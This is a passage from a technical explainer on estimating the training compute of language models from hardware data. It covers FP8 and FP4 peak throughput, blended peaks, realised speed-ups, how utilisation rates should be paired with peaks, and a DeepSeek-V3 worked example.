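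To limit the error, DeepSeek's program interrupts the sum after every 128 products. It copies the partial sum from the matrix circuits to FP32 registers in the chip's general-purpose cores, applies the scale factors, and adds the result to a running total. The scaling groups are also 128 values long, so one transfer is enough for both the scaling and the addition.

The usual count already includes these FP32 additions. A sum of 4,096 products takes 4,095 additions. If the program splits it into 32 groups of 128, each group takes 127 additions, or 4,064 in all, and joining the groups takes another 31, so the total is still 4,095. The scaling does add work. With two scale factors per group, it adds at most 64 multiplications to the 8,192 FLOP behind each output, or less than 1%. The analytic count leaves out these multiplications and the conversions to FP8.

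The accumulation format doesn't change the peak either. The width of the inputs determines the speed, and the FP8 peak on the datasheet already includes accumulation. On Blackwell chips, the FP4 peak applies even though the matrix circuits produce FP32 sums from FP4 inputs.

Nvidia's gaming GPUs are an exception because the estimator also has to match the accumulation format. The RTX 4090 has a dense FP8 peak of about 661 TFLOP/s when it accumulates in FP16 but only 330 when it accumulates in FP32.

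The transfers to the general-purpose cores take time. Zhao and colleagues list them among the main obstacles to efficient FP8 training on this generation of chips, though DeepSeek hid part of the delay by alternating two groups of threads, so that one moved partial sums while the other multiplied. If the remaining delay makes a run 10% longer, GPU-hours rise by 10% and achieved throughput falls by 9%, so their product, the training compute, stays the same.

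Such losses belong in the utilisation rate. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processor cores on each H800 for communication. Lowering the peak by 15% to allow for this would count the loss twice if the utilisation rate came from a run measured against the full datasheet peak.

### The blended peak

When a run mixes formats, the chip spends part of its time at one peak and part at another. The operations in each format take at least as long as their number divided by the peak for that format. Adding up these minimum times and dividing the total number of operations by the result gives the blended peak:

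Blended peak = 1 ÷ sum of (share of operations ÷ dense peak)

An ordinary average would be wrong here because the shares in this formula are shares of operations, and slow operations take up more than their share of the time. The average for mixed fleets of chips instead weighted each peak by GPU-hours, which measure time.

Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, a paper on software for training language models on consumer GPUs, give the numbers needed for an example. For each token, their 7-billion-parameter model needs 39.2 billion operations in FP8 for the linear layers, 3.3 billion in BF16 for the output head and 0.6 billion in BF16 for attention. BF16 therefore accounts for 3.9 of 43.1 billion operations, or 9%. With an H100's peaks, the calculation is:

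- FP8: 39.2 billion ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s = 19.8 microseconds
- BF16: 3.9 billion ÷ 989 TFLOP/s = 3.9 microseconds
- Blended peak: 43.1 billion ÷ 23.75 microseconds ≈ 1,815 TFLOP/s

The BF16 operations take 17% of the time although they are 9% of the work. The blended peak is 1.83 times the BF16 peak, so switching to FP8 could speed up this model by at most 83%, even without overhead.

Schultheis and Alistarh put the limit at 90%. Their operation counts don't support that figure, but it is close to the ordinary average of the speeds (0.91 × 2 + 0.09 × 1 = 1.91). The error is small here because the peak ratio is only 2 and the BF16 share is low.

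The measured gains were lower still:

| Model size | RTX 5060 Ti | RTX 4090 | Four L40S | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27% | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 46% | 42% | 30% | 8% |
| 3 billion | 55% | 51% | 25% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 55% | 59% | 31% | 41% |
| 14 billion | – | 54% | 41% | – |

Small models gain little because they spend more of their time on work other than matrix multiplication. FP8 also adds work, since the program has to find the scale factors, convert the numbers and rearrange matrices for the backward pass. The hardware matters too, as the DGX Spark, a desktop computer, has slow memory, and the L40S cards seem to have run into power or temperature limits. The runs in the table used one to four GPUs in a single machine, so they are a poor guide to the speed-up on a large H100 cluster. They do show that real runs can fall far short of the blended peak,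 which is an upper limit.

The LLMQ paper uses the same method to calculate utilisation. On an RTX 4090, the 7-billion-parameter model processed 4,300 tokens per second in FP8. Schultheis and Alistarh add up the minimum time per token for each format, divide the total by the actual time, and get an MFU of 61%. Measured against the card's FP8 peak of 330 TFLOP/s, the MFU at the same speed is 56%. Multiplying 61% by 330 TFLOP/s would therefore overstate the throughput by about 9%.

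### The blended peak of DeepSeek-V3

The shares for DeepSeek-V3 can be calculated from its published dimensions. The model has 61 layers and represents each token by 7,168 numbers. The linear layers in each attention layer contain 187 million weights. Each token also passes through nine experts per layer, eight chosen by the gating and one shared by all tokens. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, so the nine contain 396 million weights. The first three layers replace the experts with one large block that has the same number of weights. The FP8 work is therefore 6 × 61 × 583 million ≈ 213.5 billion FLOP (GFLOP) per token.

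The attention operator is the largest part of the computation done in BF16. In each of the 128 attention heads, comparing two tokens takes 192 multiplications and averaging takes another 128. Counting an addition with each multiplication, each pair of tokens takes 2 × 128 × 320 = 81,920 FLOP per layer. DeepSeek pre-trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, or about 2,048 on average. Over 61 layers, this comes to 10.2 GFLOP per token in the forward pass, and three times as much with the backward pass included.

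| Operation | Format | GFLOP per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | FP8 | 213.5 | 85.3% |
| Attention operator | BF16 | 30.7 | 12.3% |
| Output head | BF16 | 5.6 | 2.2% |
| Expert gating | BF16 or FP32 | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Total | | 250.4 | 100% |

The total agrees with Zhao and colleagues' figure of about 250 GFLOP per token at this sequence length. The table excludes the embedding because looking up a vector takes no multiplications.

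If the gating counts as BF16, the BF16 share is 14.7%. The blended peak is then 1 ÷ (0.853 ÷ 1,979 + 0.147 ÷ 989) ≈ 1,725 TFLOP/s, 13% below the H800's FP8 peak and 1.74 times its BF16 peak. Treating the gating as FP32 on the ordinary cores would lower the blended peak by a few percent.

The way an estimator counts attention has a larger effect. Some formulas count attention between every token and the whole sequence, including later tokens that it can't attend to. This doubles the attention count, raises the BF16 share to 24% and lowers the blended peak to about 1,600 TFLOP/s. Efficient attention programs skip most of the unused half, so the lower count is closer to the computation actually performed. The estimator has to use the same convention for both the shares and the total.

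DeepSeek also trained a small extra module that predicts one token further ahead. It reuses the weights of the output head but repeats the multiplication, which adds another 5.6 GFLOP in BF16. Including the whole module raises the BF16 share to about 16.5% and lowers the blended peak by less than 2%, to 1,700 TFLOP/s.

Sequence length matters more, because the attention operator's work per token grows with it while the linear layers' work doesn't. When DeepSeek extended the model to sequences of 32,000 tokens, attention and the output head made up more than half of the operations, and the blended peak was only about 1,280 TFLOP/s. The long-sequence phases covered less than 1% of the training tokens, so they barely affect the total for DeepSeek-V3. The effect could matter for a developer who trains on long sequences from the start.

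For a typical FP8 run, the blended peak differs from the full FP8 peak by 13%, which is less than the uncertainty in most guesses at utilisation. An estimator who doesn't know how much of the compute ran in each format can therefore use the full FP8 peak, provided the utilisation rate is also measured against that peak.

### FP4 recipes

With FP4 the correction is much larger, because every operation left in BF16 runs at a quarter or a sixth of the FP4 speed. For a run with two formats, the formula gives the highest possible speed-up over BF16:

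Maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (BF16 share + (1 − BF16 share) ÷ peak ratio)

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using NVFP4 for the three matrix multiplications in most linear layers. Training diverged when every linear layer was in FP4, and the last few layers were the most sensitive. Nvidia therefore kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, those in the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks. It generally recommends keeping about 15% in BF16, though a test with only the last four blocks in BF16 was also stable.

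If 15% of the operations run in BF16 and the peak ratio is 4, as on a B200, the maximum speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8. The BF16 operations then take 41% of the time. An ordinary average of the speeds would give 3.55, which is 29% too high.

| BF16 share of operations | Peak ratio 2 | Peak ratio 4 | Peak ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
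| 35% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

A faster FP4 circuit helps less as the BF16 share grows. Moving from a B200 to a B300 raises peak FP4 throughput by 50%, but it raises the maximum speed-up by only 24% when the BF16 share is 15%.

When a developer reports "15% in BF16", the figure usually refers to layers, and the share of operations can be much higher. In Nvidia's recipe, the output head and the attention operator also stay in a wider format. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which covers a model Nvidia trained in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens, lists more exceptions. The model has 120.6 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active. It combines expert layers with a few attention layers and many Mamba layers, which need less compute than attention on long texts.

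Nvidia used BF16 for the final 15% of the network, the linear layers around attention, and the "latent projections" that compress each token before it reaches the experts. It used MXFP8, a version of FP8 with one scale factor for every 32 values, for the output projections of the Mamba layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that converting these projections to NVFP4 in the smallest model of the family had turned up to 40% of the values into zeros.

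The following counts use the published dimensions with 40 Mamba, 40 expert and 8 attention layers, which reproduce the stated total of 120.6 billion parameters. They assume sequences of 8,192 tokens and that the final 15% has the average mix of layer types.

| Part of the model | Format | GFLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and Mamba input projections, first 85% | NVFP4 | 49.2 |
| Mamba output projections, first 85% | MXFP8 | 6.8 |
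| Experts and Mamba projections, final 15% | BF16 | 9.9 |
| Attention layers | BF16 | 3.3 |
| Output head, latent projections and gating | BF16 | 5.7 |

BF16 accounts for about 25% of the operations, MXFP8 for 9% and NVFP4 for 66%. In a GB200 rack, these formats have peaks of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 TFLOP/s respectively, so the blended peak is about 5,400 TFLOP/s, or 2.2 times the BF16 peak. Like DeepSeek-V3, the model also has extra modules that predict further tokens, and these are trained in BF16. They run twice per token, each time with the output head, and add about 9 GFLOP. Including them raises the BF16 share to a third and lowers the maximum speed-up over BF16 to 1.9 times.

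An estimator who combined the full FP4 peak with a utilisation rate measured against a blended peak would therefore overestimate the compute of such a run by a factor of about two. This error is as large as the one from confusing BF16 and FP8 on an H100, even though the estimator identified the main format correctly.

Nvidia has since used the same recipe for a larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports pre-training in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens with 55 billion active parameters, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. That is twice the pre-training compute of Reflection AI's Beam, so FP4 training is no longer experimental at this scale. Nvidia still kept 16 of the 108 layers in higher precision and made the same kinds of exceptions as in the smaller model, which add up to a long list.

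Such exceptions may shrink as recipes improve, but the evidence is mixed. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several recipes, but an 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers were in NVFP4. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, the same model trained stably to a trillion tokens and finished with a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16. However, *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained for about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers. The two models differ in architecture as well as size, so size alone probably doesn't determine whether the exceptions are necessary. An estimator should take the BF16 share from the run's own report where possible.

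Some developers change format partway through a run. The Dory run switched from NVFP4 to BF16 at 4.5 trillion tokens and continued to 6 trillion, so BF16 covered about 24% of the tokens. NVFP4 had made training about 20% faster, so the BF16 phase took roughly 28% of the GPU-hours if nothing else affected the speed. An estimator can calculate compute separately for each phase if the GPU-hours are reported by phase. If only the total is available, the estimator has to include the later phase in the blended peak as additional BF16 operations.

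Nvidia tested a similar switch on its 12-billion-parameter model and found that moving to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap in loss with an FP8 run. If 15% of the operations are in BF16 before the switch and all of them are afterwards, the BF16 share over the whole run is 30%. The maximum speed-up at a peak ratio of 4 then drops from 2.8 to 2.1. Nvidia could close most of the gap in loss by switching only the forward pass. That is a third of the work, so the switch would put 6% of the run's total computation into BF16.

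Current FP4 software falls short of even the blended peak. Hu measured an 8-billion-parameter model on GB200 chips with every linear layer in its 32 blocks in FP4. Attention and the output head, which made up about 19% of the operations, stayed in BF16, so the model could run at most 2.6 times as fast as in BF16 alone. Nvidia's standard software reached 1.47 times the BF16 speed, and Hu's fastest custom version reached 2.01 times, perhaps partly because it also processed larger batches. Much of the remaining time goes into finding scale factors and packing numbers for the matrix circuits.

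### Runs that are FP4 in name only

Developers sometimes describe a run as FP4 although the chip never multiplies FP4 numbers. The experiments in *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) ran on A800s, the export version of the A100, which have no FP4 circuits. The program rounded values to ones FP4 can represent, then multiplied them in a wider format. This reproduces FP4's rounding errors without its speed, and the extra rounding made training slower than ordinary BF16. The simulated run used four eight-GPU servers, compared with two for the BF16 run. The 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s applies to both runs, but the simulation has a lower utilisation rate.

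*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a related technique that DeepSeek used after pre-training its next large model. To prepare the experts for use in FP4, the program rounded their weights to FP4, then converted them to FP8 before multiplying. The conversion is lossless because FP8 can represent every FP4 value and has enough range to absorb the scale factors. The FP8 peak therefore applies to this phase, even though the weights hold only FP4 values. When the model generated attempts for reinforcement learning, the program used the FP4 weights directly, but the FP4 peak doesn't necessarily apply there, because Nvidia's matrix circuits reach their FP4 speed only if both inputs are in FP4. The estimator also needs to know the format of the activations.

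## Pairing the peak with a utilisation rate on the same basis

A hardware-based estimate uses the product of the peak and the utilisation rate, so 40% of an H100's BF16 peak and 20% of its FP8 peak give the same result. However, authors often publish a rate without saying which peak they divided by, and estimators often borrow a rate from a run in a different format.

### What published rates are measured against

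*CCL-Bench 1.0* always divides by the BF16 peak, and Hu does the same for FP4 runs. This makes percentages for the same model and chip directly comparable, so twice the MFU means twice as many tokens per second. However, the percentage no longer shows how busy the matrix circuits were. Hu describes it as a measure of effective training throughput rather than FP4 occupancy, and points out that it can exceed 100%.

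Other authors divide by the peak for the format of the run, so utilisation cannot exceed 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* does this, and its A100 tests show that the format must be the one the hardware used. The training software ran "FP32" multiplications on the Tensor Cores in TF32, a shortened version of FP32, so the right peak was 156 TFLOP/s. Dividing by the A100's ordinary FP32 peak of 19.5 TFLOP/s would have given an MFU eight times as high.

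A third option is the blended peak. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an Nvidia training run that combined NVFP4, FP8 and BF16. For 608 other training jobs on H100s, the paper divides by the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. Readers therefore have to check which peak each figure uses, even within one paper.

Hu's measurements on GB200 chips show how much the conventions can differ. Hu reports the tokens per second and the share of the BF16 peak, and the other columns follow from the operations per token and the chip's peaks.

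| Run | Tokens per second per GPU | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak (2,500) | Share of blended peak (5,460) | Share of FP4 peak (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,812 | 1,089 | 44% | – | – |
| NVFP4, Nvidia's software | 27,622 | 1,600 | 64% | 29% | 16% |
| MXFP4, Hu's fastest version | 37,877 | 2,194 | 88% | 40% | 22% |

The blended peak is 2.2 times the BF16 peak, but by the count in the previous section the same model could run at most 2.6 times as fast as in BF16. The first figure is lower because Hu's count includes attention to later tokens, which raises the BF16 share of operations from 19% to 28%. The throughput column uses Hu's count, so the blended peak has to use it too.

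Converting a rate from one basis to another takes one step:

New utilisation rate = old utilisation rate × old peak ÷ new peak

Hu's fastest run reached 88% of the 2,500 TFLOP/s BF16 peak, or 2,200 TFLOP/s, which is 22% of the 10,000 TFLOP/s FP4 peak. Multiplying 88% by the FP4 peak would give 8,800 TFLOP/s, four times the actual speed. Multiplying 22% by the BF16 peak would give 550 TFLOP/s, a quarter of the actual speed.

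If a paper doesn't state which peak it used, the reader can sometimes infer it from the size of the rate. H100s and A100s sustain only about 80% to 90% of their BF16 peak in pure matrix multiplication, so a training run with an MFU of 88% almost certainly used a narrower format and was measured against the BF16 peak. A rate of 20% is harder to interpret, because it could describe a decent FP8 run measured against the FP8 peak or a slow run measured against the BF16 peak. A figure in TFLOP/s per GPU or tokens per second per GPU is safer to use, since neither depends on a peak.

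Changes in MFU during a run can also mislead. Pedersen and colleagues followed their mixed-precision run on 6,144 GB200s for about 30 days, during which engineers switched to BF16 alone several times for debugging. Throughput per GPU stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because the peak in the denominator fell. At a constant 1,000 TFLOP/s, switching from the blended peak of 5,400 TFLOP/s calculated earlier for Nemotron 3 Super to the BF16 peak would raise MFU from 19% to 40%.

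### Measured speed-ups

When a developer hasn't published a utilisation rate for an FP8 or FP4 run, estimators usually rely on rates from BF16 runs. To adapt a BF16 rate to the lower format, they need the realised speed-up, which is how much faster the whole run goes in that format.

The highest FP8 figures come from large dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters. *TorchAO* (2025), a paper on a software library for low-precision training, reports them for models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (Wang, Cai et al., 2025) measured two much smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts architecture on 256 GPUs of the H100's generation. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (Patel, Jain and Bhalla, 2026) kept the linear layers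 in BF16 and converted only the attention operator to FP8, which DeepSeek had left in BF16 or FP32.

| Model | Chips | What ran in the lower format | Speed relative to BF16 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 512 H100s | FP8, one scale factor per matrix | up to 1.50 | *TorchAO* |
| 70 billion | 1,920 H200s | FP8, one scale factor per row | up to 1.43 | *TorchAO* |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | probably H100 class | FP8 linear layers | 1.13–1.19 | Wang, Cai and colleagues |
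| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | probably H100 class | FP8 linear layers | 1.04–1.11 | Wang, Cai and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 671 billion | 256 H100 class | FP8 experts, standard method | 0.96–1.03 | Wang, Su and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 671 billion | 256 H100 class | FP8 experts, fewer conversions | 1.01–1.16 | Wang, Su and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, 32,768-token texts | 16 B200s | MXFP8 attention only | 1.05 | Patel and colleagues |
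| Qwen3, 4 billion, 4,096-token texts | 16 B200s | MXFP8 attention only | 0.98 | Patel and colleagues |
| Llama 3 design, 8 billion | 32 GB200s | FP4 linear layers | 1.44–2.01 | Hu |

None of the FP8 runs came close to the twofold speedup that the peak ratio implies, and some were slower than BF16. Schultheis and Alistarh measured gains of about 50% for sufficiently large models on single consumer GPUs, comparable to the best gains in these runs.

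Headline figures tend to be higher than the ones in the table, usually because of the baseline or what the authors timed. Wang, Cai and colleagues advertise up to 22% less training time, or a 28% gain in speed (1 ÷ 0.78 = 1.28), but their times cover only the forward and backward passes. Their reported throughput in the same tests rises by only 4% to 19%, probably because it also includes work that FP8 doesn't speed up, such as the optimiser's update of the weights. A developer's GPU-hours cover the whole step, so the table uses the throughput figures.

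Wang, Su and colleagues claim up to 21% higher throughput, and in places they describe this as a gain over BF16. Their measurements show that the 21% is relative to the standard FP8 method, which was 4% slower than BF16 in that test. The largest gain over BF16 was 16%, with the experts spread over 32 GPUs. BF16 was slowest in that arrangement, so a developer training in BF16 would have chosen a different one. Among the settings that both formats could run, BF16 reached at most 1,178 tokens per second per GPU and FP8 reached 1,193, a gain of about 1%. The team also switched off the overlap between computation and communication to isolate the effect of the number format, so a production run could show a somewhat different gain.

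A reported gain in MFU is even harder to interpret. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which covers the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, gives "+15% MFU" for FP8 and related optimisations over BF16 training. Both MFU figures must use the BF16 peak as the denominator, because if the FP8 run's MFU were a share of the FP8 peak, any increase would mean that the run had more than doubled its speed. The 15% could be a relative gain, which would be a speed-up of 1.15, or a gain of 15 percentage points, which would be a speed-up of 1.43 if MFU rose from 35% to 50%, for example.

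Chipmakers' own statements need the same care. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, puts the throughput of MXFP8 on Blackwell chips at twice that of BF16, which is the peak ratio. The paper's training experiments don't show that this speed-up was realised, because they simulated MXFP8 by rounding the inputs and then multiplying them in BF16. In the 6,144-GPU run that Pedersen and colleagues describe, the realised speed-up was close to 1 if throughput was about the same in mixed precision and in BF16, although settings other than the format may have changed during the debugging periods.

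Hu's comparison slightly favours FP4 over BF16. To save memory, the BF16 run recomputed four of its 32 blocks in the backward pass, while the FP4 runs recomputed one. Recomputing the three extra blocks adds roughly 3% to the BF16 run's arithmetic, so a small part of the speed-up comes from FP4 leaving more memory free. A developer using FP4 would also get this gain, so it belongs in the realised speed-up, but its size depends on how much memory the chips have.

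### Why the gains fall short of the peak ratio

A narrower format speeds up only the matrix multiplications that use it. The rest of each training step takes as long as before, and converting the numbers adds new work:

Realised speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ peak ratio + overhead)

Here f is the share of the BF16 step time spent on the multiplications that switch format, and the overhead is the added conversion time as a share of the same step. If f is 0.5 and the peak ratio is 2, those multiplications take a quarter of the original step time instead of half. The new step takes 0.75 of the old time, so the run is 1.33 times as fast. An overhead of 5% lowers the speed-up to 1.25. With a peak ratio of 4 and no overhead, the speed-up would be 1.6, and even an infinitely fast matrix circuit could only double the speed.

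The formula resembles the one for the maximum speed-up of a mixed-precision run, but that one used shares of operations and assumed that the chip only multiplied matrices. Here f is a share of time, and the rest of the step includes waiting for memory and for other chips. TorchAO's speed-up of 1.5 on H100s requires an f of at least two-thirds. The speed-up of 1.19 that Wang, Cai and colleagues measured requires an f of about a third if there is no overhead.

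Patel and colleagues published enough timings to test this reasoning. With texts of 32,768 tokens, a B200 took 1.95 seconds per text in BF16. Attention took 26.3 milliseconds in each of the 36 layers, or 0.95 seconds in total, which is 49% of that time. In MXFP8, attention took 23.7 milliseconds per layer, 1.11 times as fast. That should make the whole run 5% faster, and the measured gain was 4.9%.

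Attention itself gained only 11% for two reasons. The backward pass, which takes about three-quarters of the attention time, still multiplied in BF16. The forward pass also needed extra steps to prepare the MXFP8 numbers and to keep later tokens from affecting the scale factors of earlier ones. Preparation time grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention calculation time grows with its square. At 4,096 tokens, preparation took 0.07 milliseconds and the main part of the forward calculation took 0.51 milliseconds. At 32,768 tokens, they took 0.13 and 5.5 milliseconds. This is why the same method slowed training on short texts.

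In mixture-of-experts models, a large part of the overhead arises when chips exchange tokens. Sending a token in FP8 should take half as long as in BF16, because FP8 uses half as many bits. In the smallest test by Wang, Su and colleagues, the transfer time fell from 0.54 to 0.33 milliseconds, but converting the numbers before and after the transfer added 0.21 milliseconds, which cancelled the gain. For large transfers among 32 GPUs, the total time including conversions fell from 7.3 to 4.5 milliseconds. By their count, a scheme like DeepSeek's needs up to twelve conversions for one forward and backward pass through an expert layer. Their own method needs two, which explains most of its advantage over the standard FP8 method.

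FP8 also affected the Qwen2.5 models unevenly. For the 7-billion-parameter model on texts of about 8,000 tokens, the backward pass took 39% less time, but the forward pass took 31% more (2,300 milliseconds, up from 1,760). The forward pass slowed down in three of the four tests, probably because the program does much of the scaling and rounding there, while the backward pass has twice as many multiplications for FP8 to speed up.

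Even matrix multiplications on their own speed up by less than the ratio of the peaks. Pedersen and colleagues timed them on a GB200. For matrices with sides of 4,096 or more, FP8 was about 1.84 times as fast as BF16, compared with a peak ratio of 2, and NVFP4 was about 3.4 times as fast, compared with a peak ratio of 4. The shortfall shrinks as the matrices grow. They attribute part of it to the scale factors, which the chip has to load along with the numbers. A typical tile of an NVFP4 multiplication needs twelve blocks of scale factors, compared with three for an FP8 tile.

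### The rate to assume for a lower-precision run

The realised speed-up makes it possible to adapt a BF16 rate to a run in another format. If a model reaches 40% of the BF16 peak on H100s, its throughput is 0.40 × 989 = 396 TFLOP/s. If FP8 makes the run 1.3 times as fast, the throughput rises to 514 TFLOP/s, which is 26% of the FP8 peak. In general:

Utilisation in the lower format = BF16 utilisation × realised speed-up ÷ peak ratio

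In this example, the adjusted utilisation rate is 0.40 × 1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.26, or 26%. Keeping the 40% would be correct only if FP8 made training twice as fast in practice, and none of the measured FP8 runs were that much faster.

Utilisation drops in the same way for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the faster test, it ran at 453 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 537 TFLOP/s in FP8. Those speeds are too high for an A100. If the chips were H100s, the BF16 run reached 46% of the BF16 peak, while the FP8 run, though faster, reached 27% of the FP8 peak.

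A speed-up of 1.3 is a reasonable default for FP8, but the evidence supports anything from about 1.0 to 1.5, which turns a BF16 rate of 40% into 20% to 30% of the FP8 peak. Speed-ups in the upper half of that range suit large dense models with well-tuned software. For mixture-of-experts models, the few published comparisons suggest 1.0 to 1.2. For FP4 on a B200, where the peak is 4 times the BF16 peak, Hu's speed-ups of 1.44 to 2.01 turn the same 40% into 14% to 20%. On a B300, they would give only 10% to 13%, because the FP4 peak is 1.5 times as high as on a B200.

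An estimator who prefers a blended peak should use the ratio of that peak to the BF16 peak in the formula. With DeepSeek-V3's mix of formats, the ratio is 1.74, so the utilisation rate becomes 0.40 × 1.3 ÷ 1.74 = 0.30. Multiplying 30% by the blended peak gives the same 514 TFLOP/s as multiplying 26% by the full FP8 peak.

The BF16 utilisation rate is often the less reliable input. In a review of Nvidia's internal clusters, Pedersen and colleagues treat 35% to 50% as healthy, but they measured an average of about 20% over two weeks. The 608 H100 jobs averaged 25%. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, and jobs on 5,888 GPUs only 14%. Many of these jobs were research experiments, and a developer who spends tens of millions of dollars on one run has more reason to tune it, but a rate of 40% is still more typical of a well-run job than of an average one.

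The next table shows the effect of always assuming 40% utilisation, whichever peak is used. The chip is an H100, the BF16 run actually reaches 40%, and FP8 makes the same run 1.3 times as fast.

| Format of the run | Peak used in the estimate | Actual throughput (TFLOP/s) | Estimated throughput (TFLOP/s) | Error in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 396 | 396 | none |
| BF16 | FP8 | 396 | 792 | 2 times too high |
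| FP8 | BF16 | 514 | 396 | 23% too low |
| FP8 | FP8 | 514 | 792 | 54% too high |

For the FP8 run, the estimate that uses the BF16 peak is closer to the truth than the one that uses the FP8 peak. This is because 40% is a BF16 utilisation rate, so pairing it with the BF16 peak leaves out only the speed-up from FP8. Switching to the FP8 peak makes the estimate worse unless the estimator also lowers the rate.

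Using the BF16 peak makes the estimate too low by a factor equal to the realised speed-up, while using the FP8 peak makes it too high by a factor of 2 divided by the speed-up. The two factors are equal at a speed-up of √2, or about 1.41, and below that the BF16 peak gives the smaller error. Of the FP8 speed-ups given above, only TorchAO's for large dense models and the best ones that Schultheis and Alistarh measured on consumer GPUs are higher than √2. With a peak ratio of 4, the factors are equal at a speed-up of 2, which only Hu's fastest FP4 version reached.

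The errors with FP4 are also larger. Suppose a run on B200s, with a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, would reach 40% utilisation in BF16 and runs 1.5 times as fast in FP4. Its throughput is then 1,350 TFLOP/s. Taking 40% of the FP4 peak gives 3,600 TFLOP/s, about 2.7 times the actual throughput, while taking 40% of the BF16 peak gives 900 TFLOP/s, a third too low. An estimator who doesn't know the speed-up of an FP4 run should therefore start from the BF16 peak and a BF16 utilisation rate, and treat the result as probably somewhat low.

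### Monitoring figures that look like MFU

Some reports give a "GPU utilisation" taken from a monitoring tool such as Nvidia's `nvidia-smi`. This is the share of time the chip was running any program, however slowly. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* compares it with MFU in single-GPU training tests. With one text per batch, the Nvidia chips showed a GPU utilisation of 40% to 55% but an MFU of about 1%. With 128 texts per batch, GPU utilisation was near 90% and MFU was between 28% and 44%. On AMD's MI210, GPU utilisation was 100% at every batch size.

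A GPU can therefore have a utilisation of 95% at almost any throughput. Multiplying 95% by the H100's BF16 peak gives 940 TFLOP/s, which is 2.4 times the throughput of a run with an MFU of 40%. For the FP8 run in the table, multiplying 95% by the FP8 peak would overstate the compute by a factor of 3.7.

Hardware counters are more informative. Nvidia's chips record the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are working. Pedersen and colleagues multiply this share by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the speed assumed in the advertised peak, and call the result overall FLOP utilisation. The clock correction matters because chips slow down under heavy load to limit power and heat. The H100's peak assumes 1,830 MHz for the Tensor Cores, but during one sustained BF16 multiplication the clock averaged 1,352 MHz. At that speed, Tensor Cores busy in every cycle would deliver only 74%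 of the peak.

The counter treats a busy cycle the same in every format, so its reading is a share of the peak for the operations that ran. That is the FP8 peak for a run entirely in FP8, and the blended peak for a mixed-precision run. On the 6,144-GPU run, the counter-based figure was on average within one percentage point of the MFU calculated on that basis. Multiplying a counter reading from an FP8 run by the BF16 peak would halve the estimate.

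Counters also include recomputed operations, which MFU leaves out. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run with an MFU of 40% would show about 53% utilisation on the counters. A compute estimate based on the counters would be a third higher than the analytic count, and multiplying it by 6/8 makes the two comparable. If the program recomputes only some layers, the correction is smaller.

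Padding also slightly increases the number of operations, because the chip processes matrices in fixed-size tiles and fills incomplete tiles with zeros, which it multiplies like any other numbers. For large matrices whose sides are multiples of 128, Pedersen and colleagues found that this added 2% to 3% on average and about 9% at most.

Despite these differences, counters can expose mistakes in a developer's own MFU. One 288-GPU job for a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model had a reported MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best in the fleet, but the counters showed 26%. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the training software counted operations as if the experts processed all 2,048. Correcting the count lowered the MFU to 18%. Full recomputation and some padding would roughly account for the gap between 18% and 26%. Anyone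 who had multiplied the reported 54% by the GPU-seconds and the correct peak would have overestimated the training compute threefold.

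## Worked example: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek has published enough about the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 for an outsider to estimate its compute both ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of the run, and in 2025 Zhao and colleagues added speed measurements comparing two network layouts on the cluster of 2,048 H800s. The cluster processed 272.80 billion tokens a day with the layout DeepSeek had built for V3 and 272.52 billion with a more conventional one, so the choice of layout makes almost no difference to the estimate.

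| Quantity | Published value |
|---|---|
| Pre-training time | 2.664 million H800-hours |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion |
| Operations per token | about 250 GFLOP |
| Speed of the cluster | 272.8 billion tokens per day |
| Achieved throughput per GPU | 385 TFLOP/s (causal attention) or 432 TFLOP/s (full attention) |
| MFU | 38.94% (causal attention) or 43.73% (full attention) |

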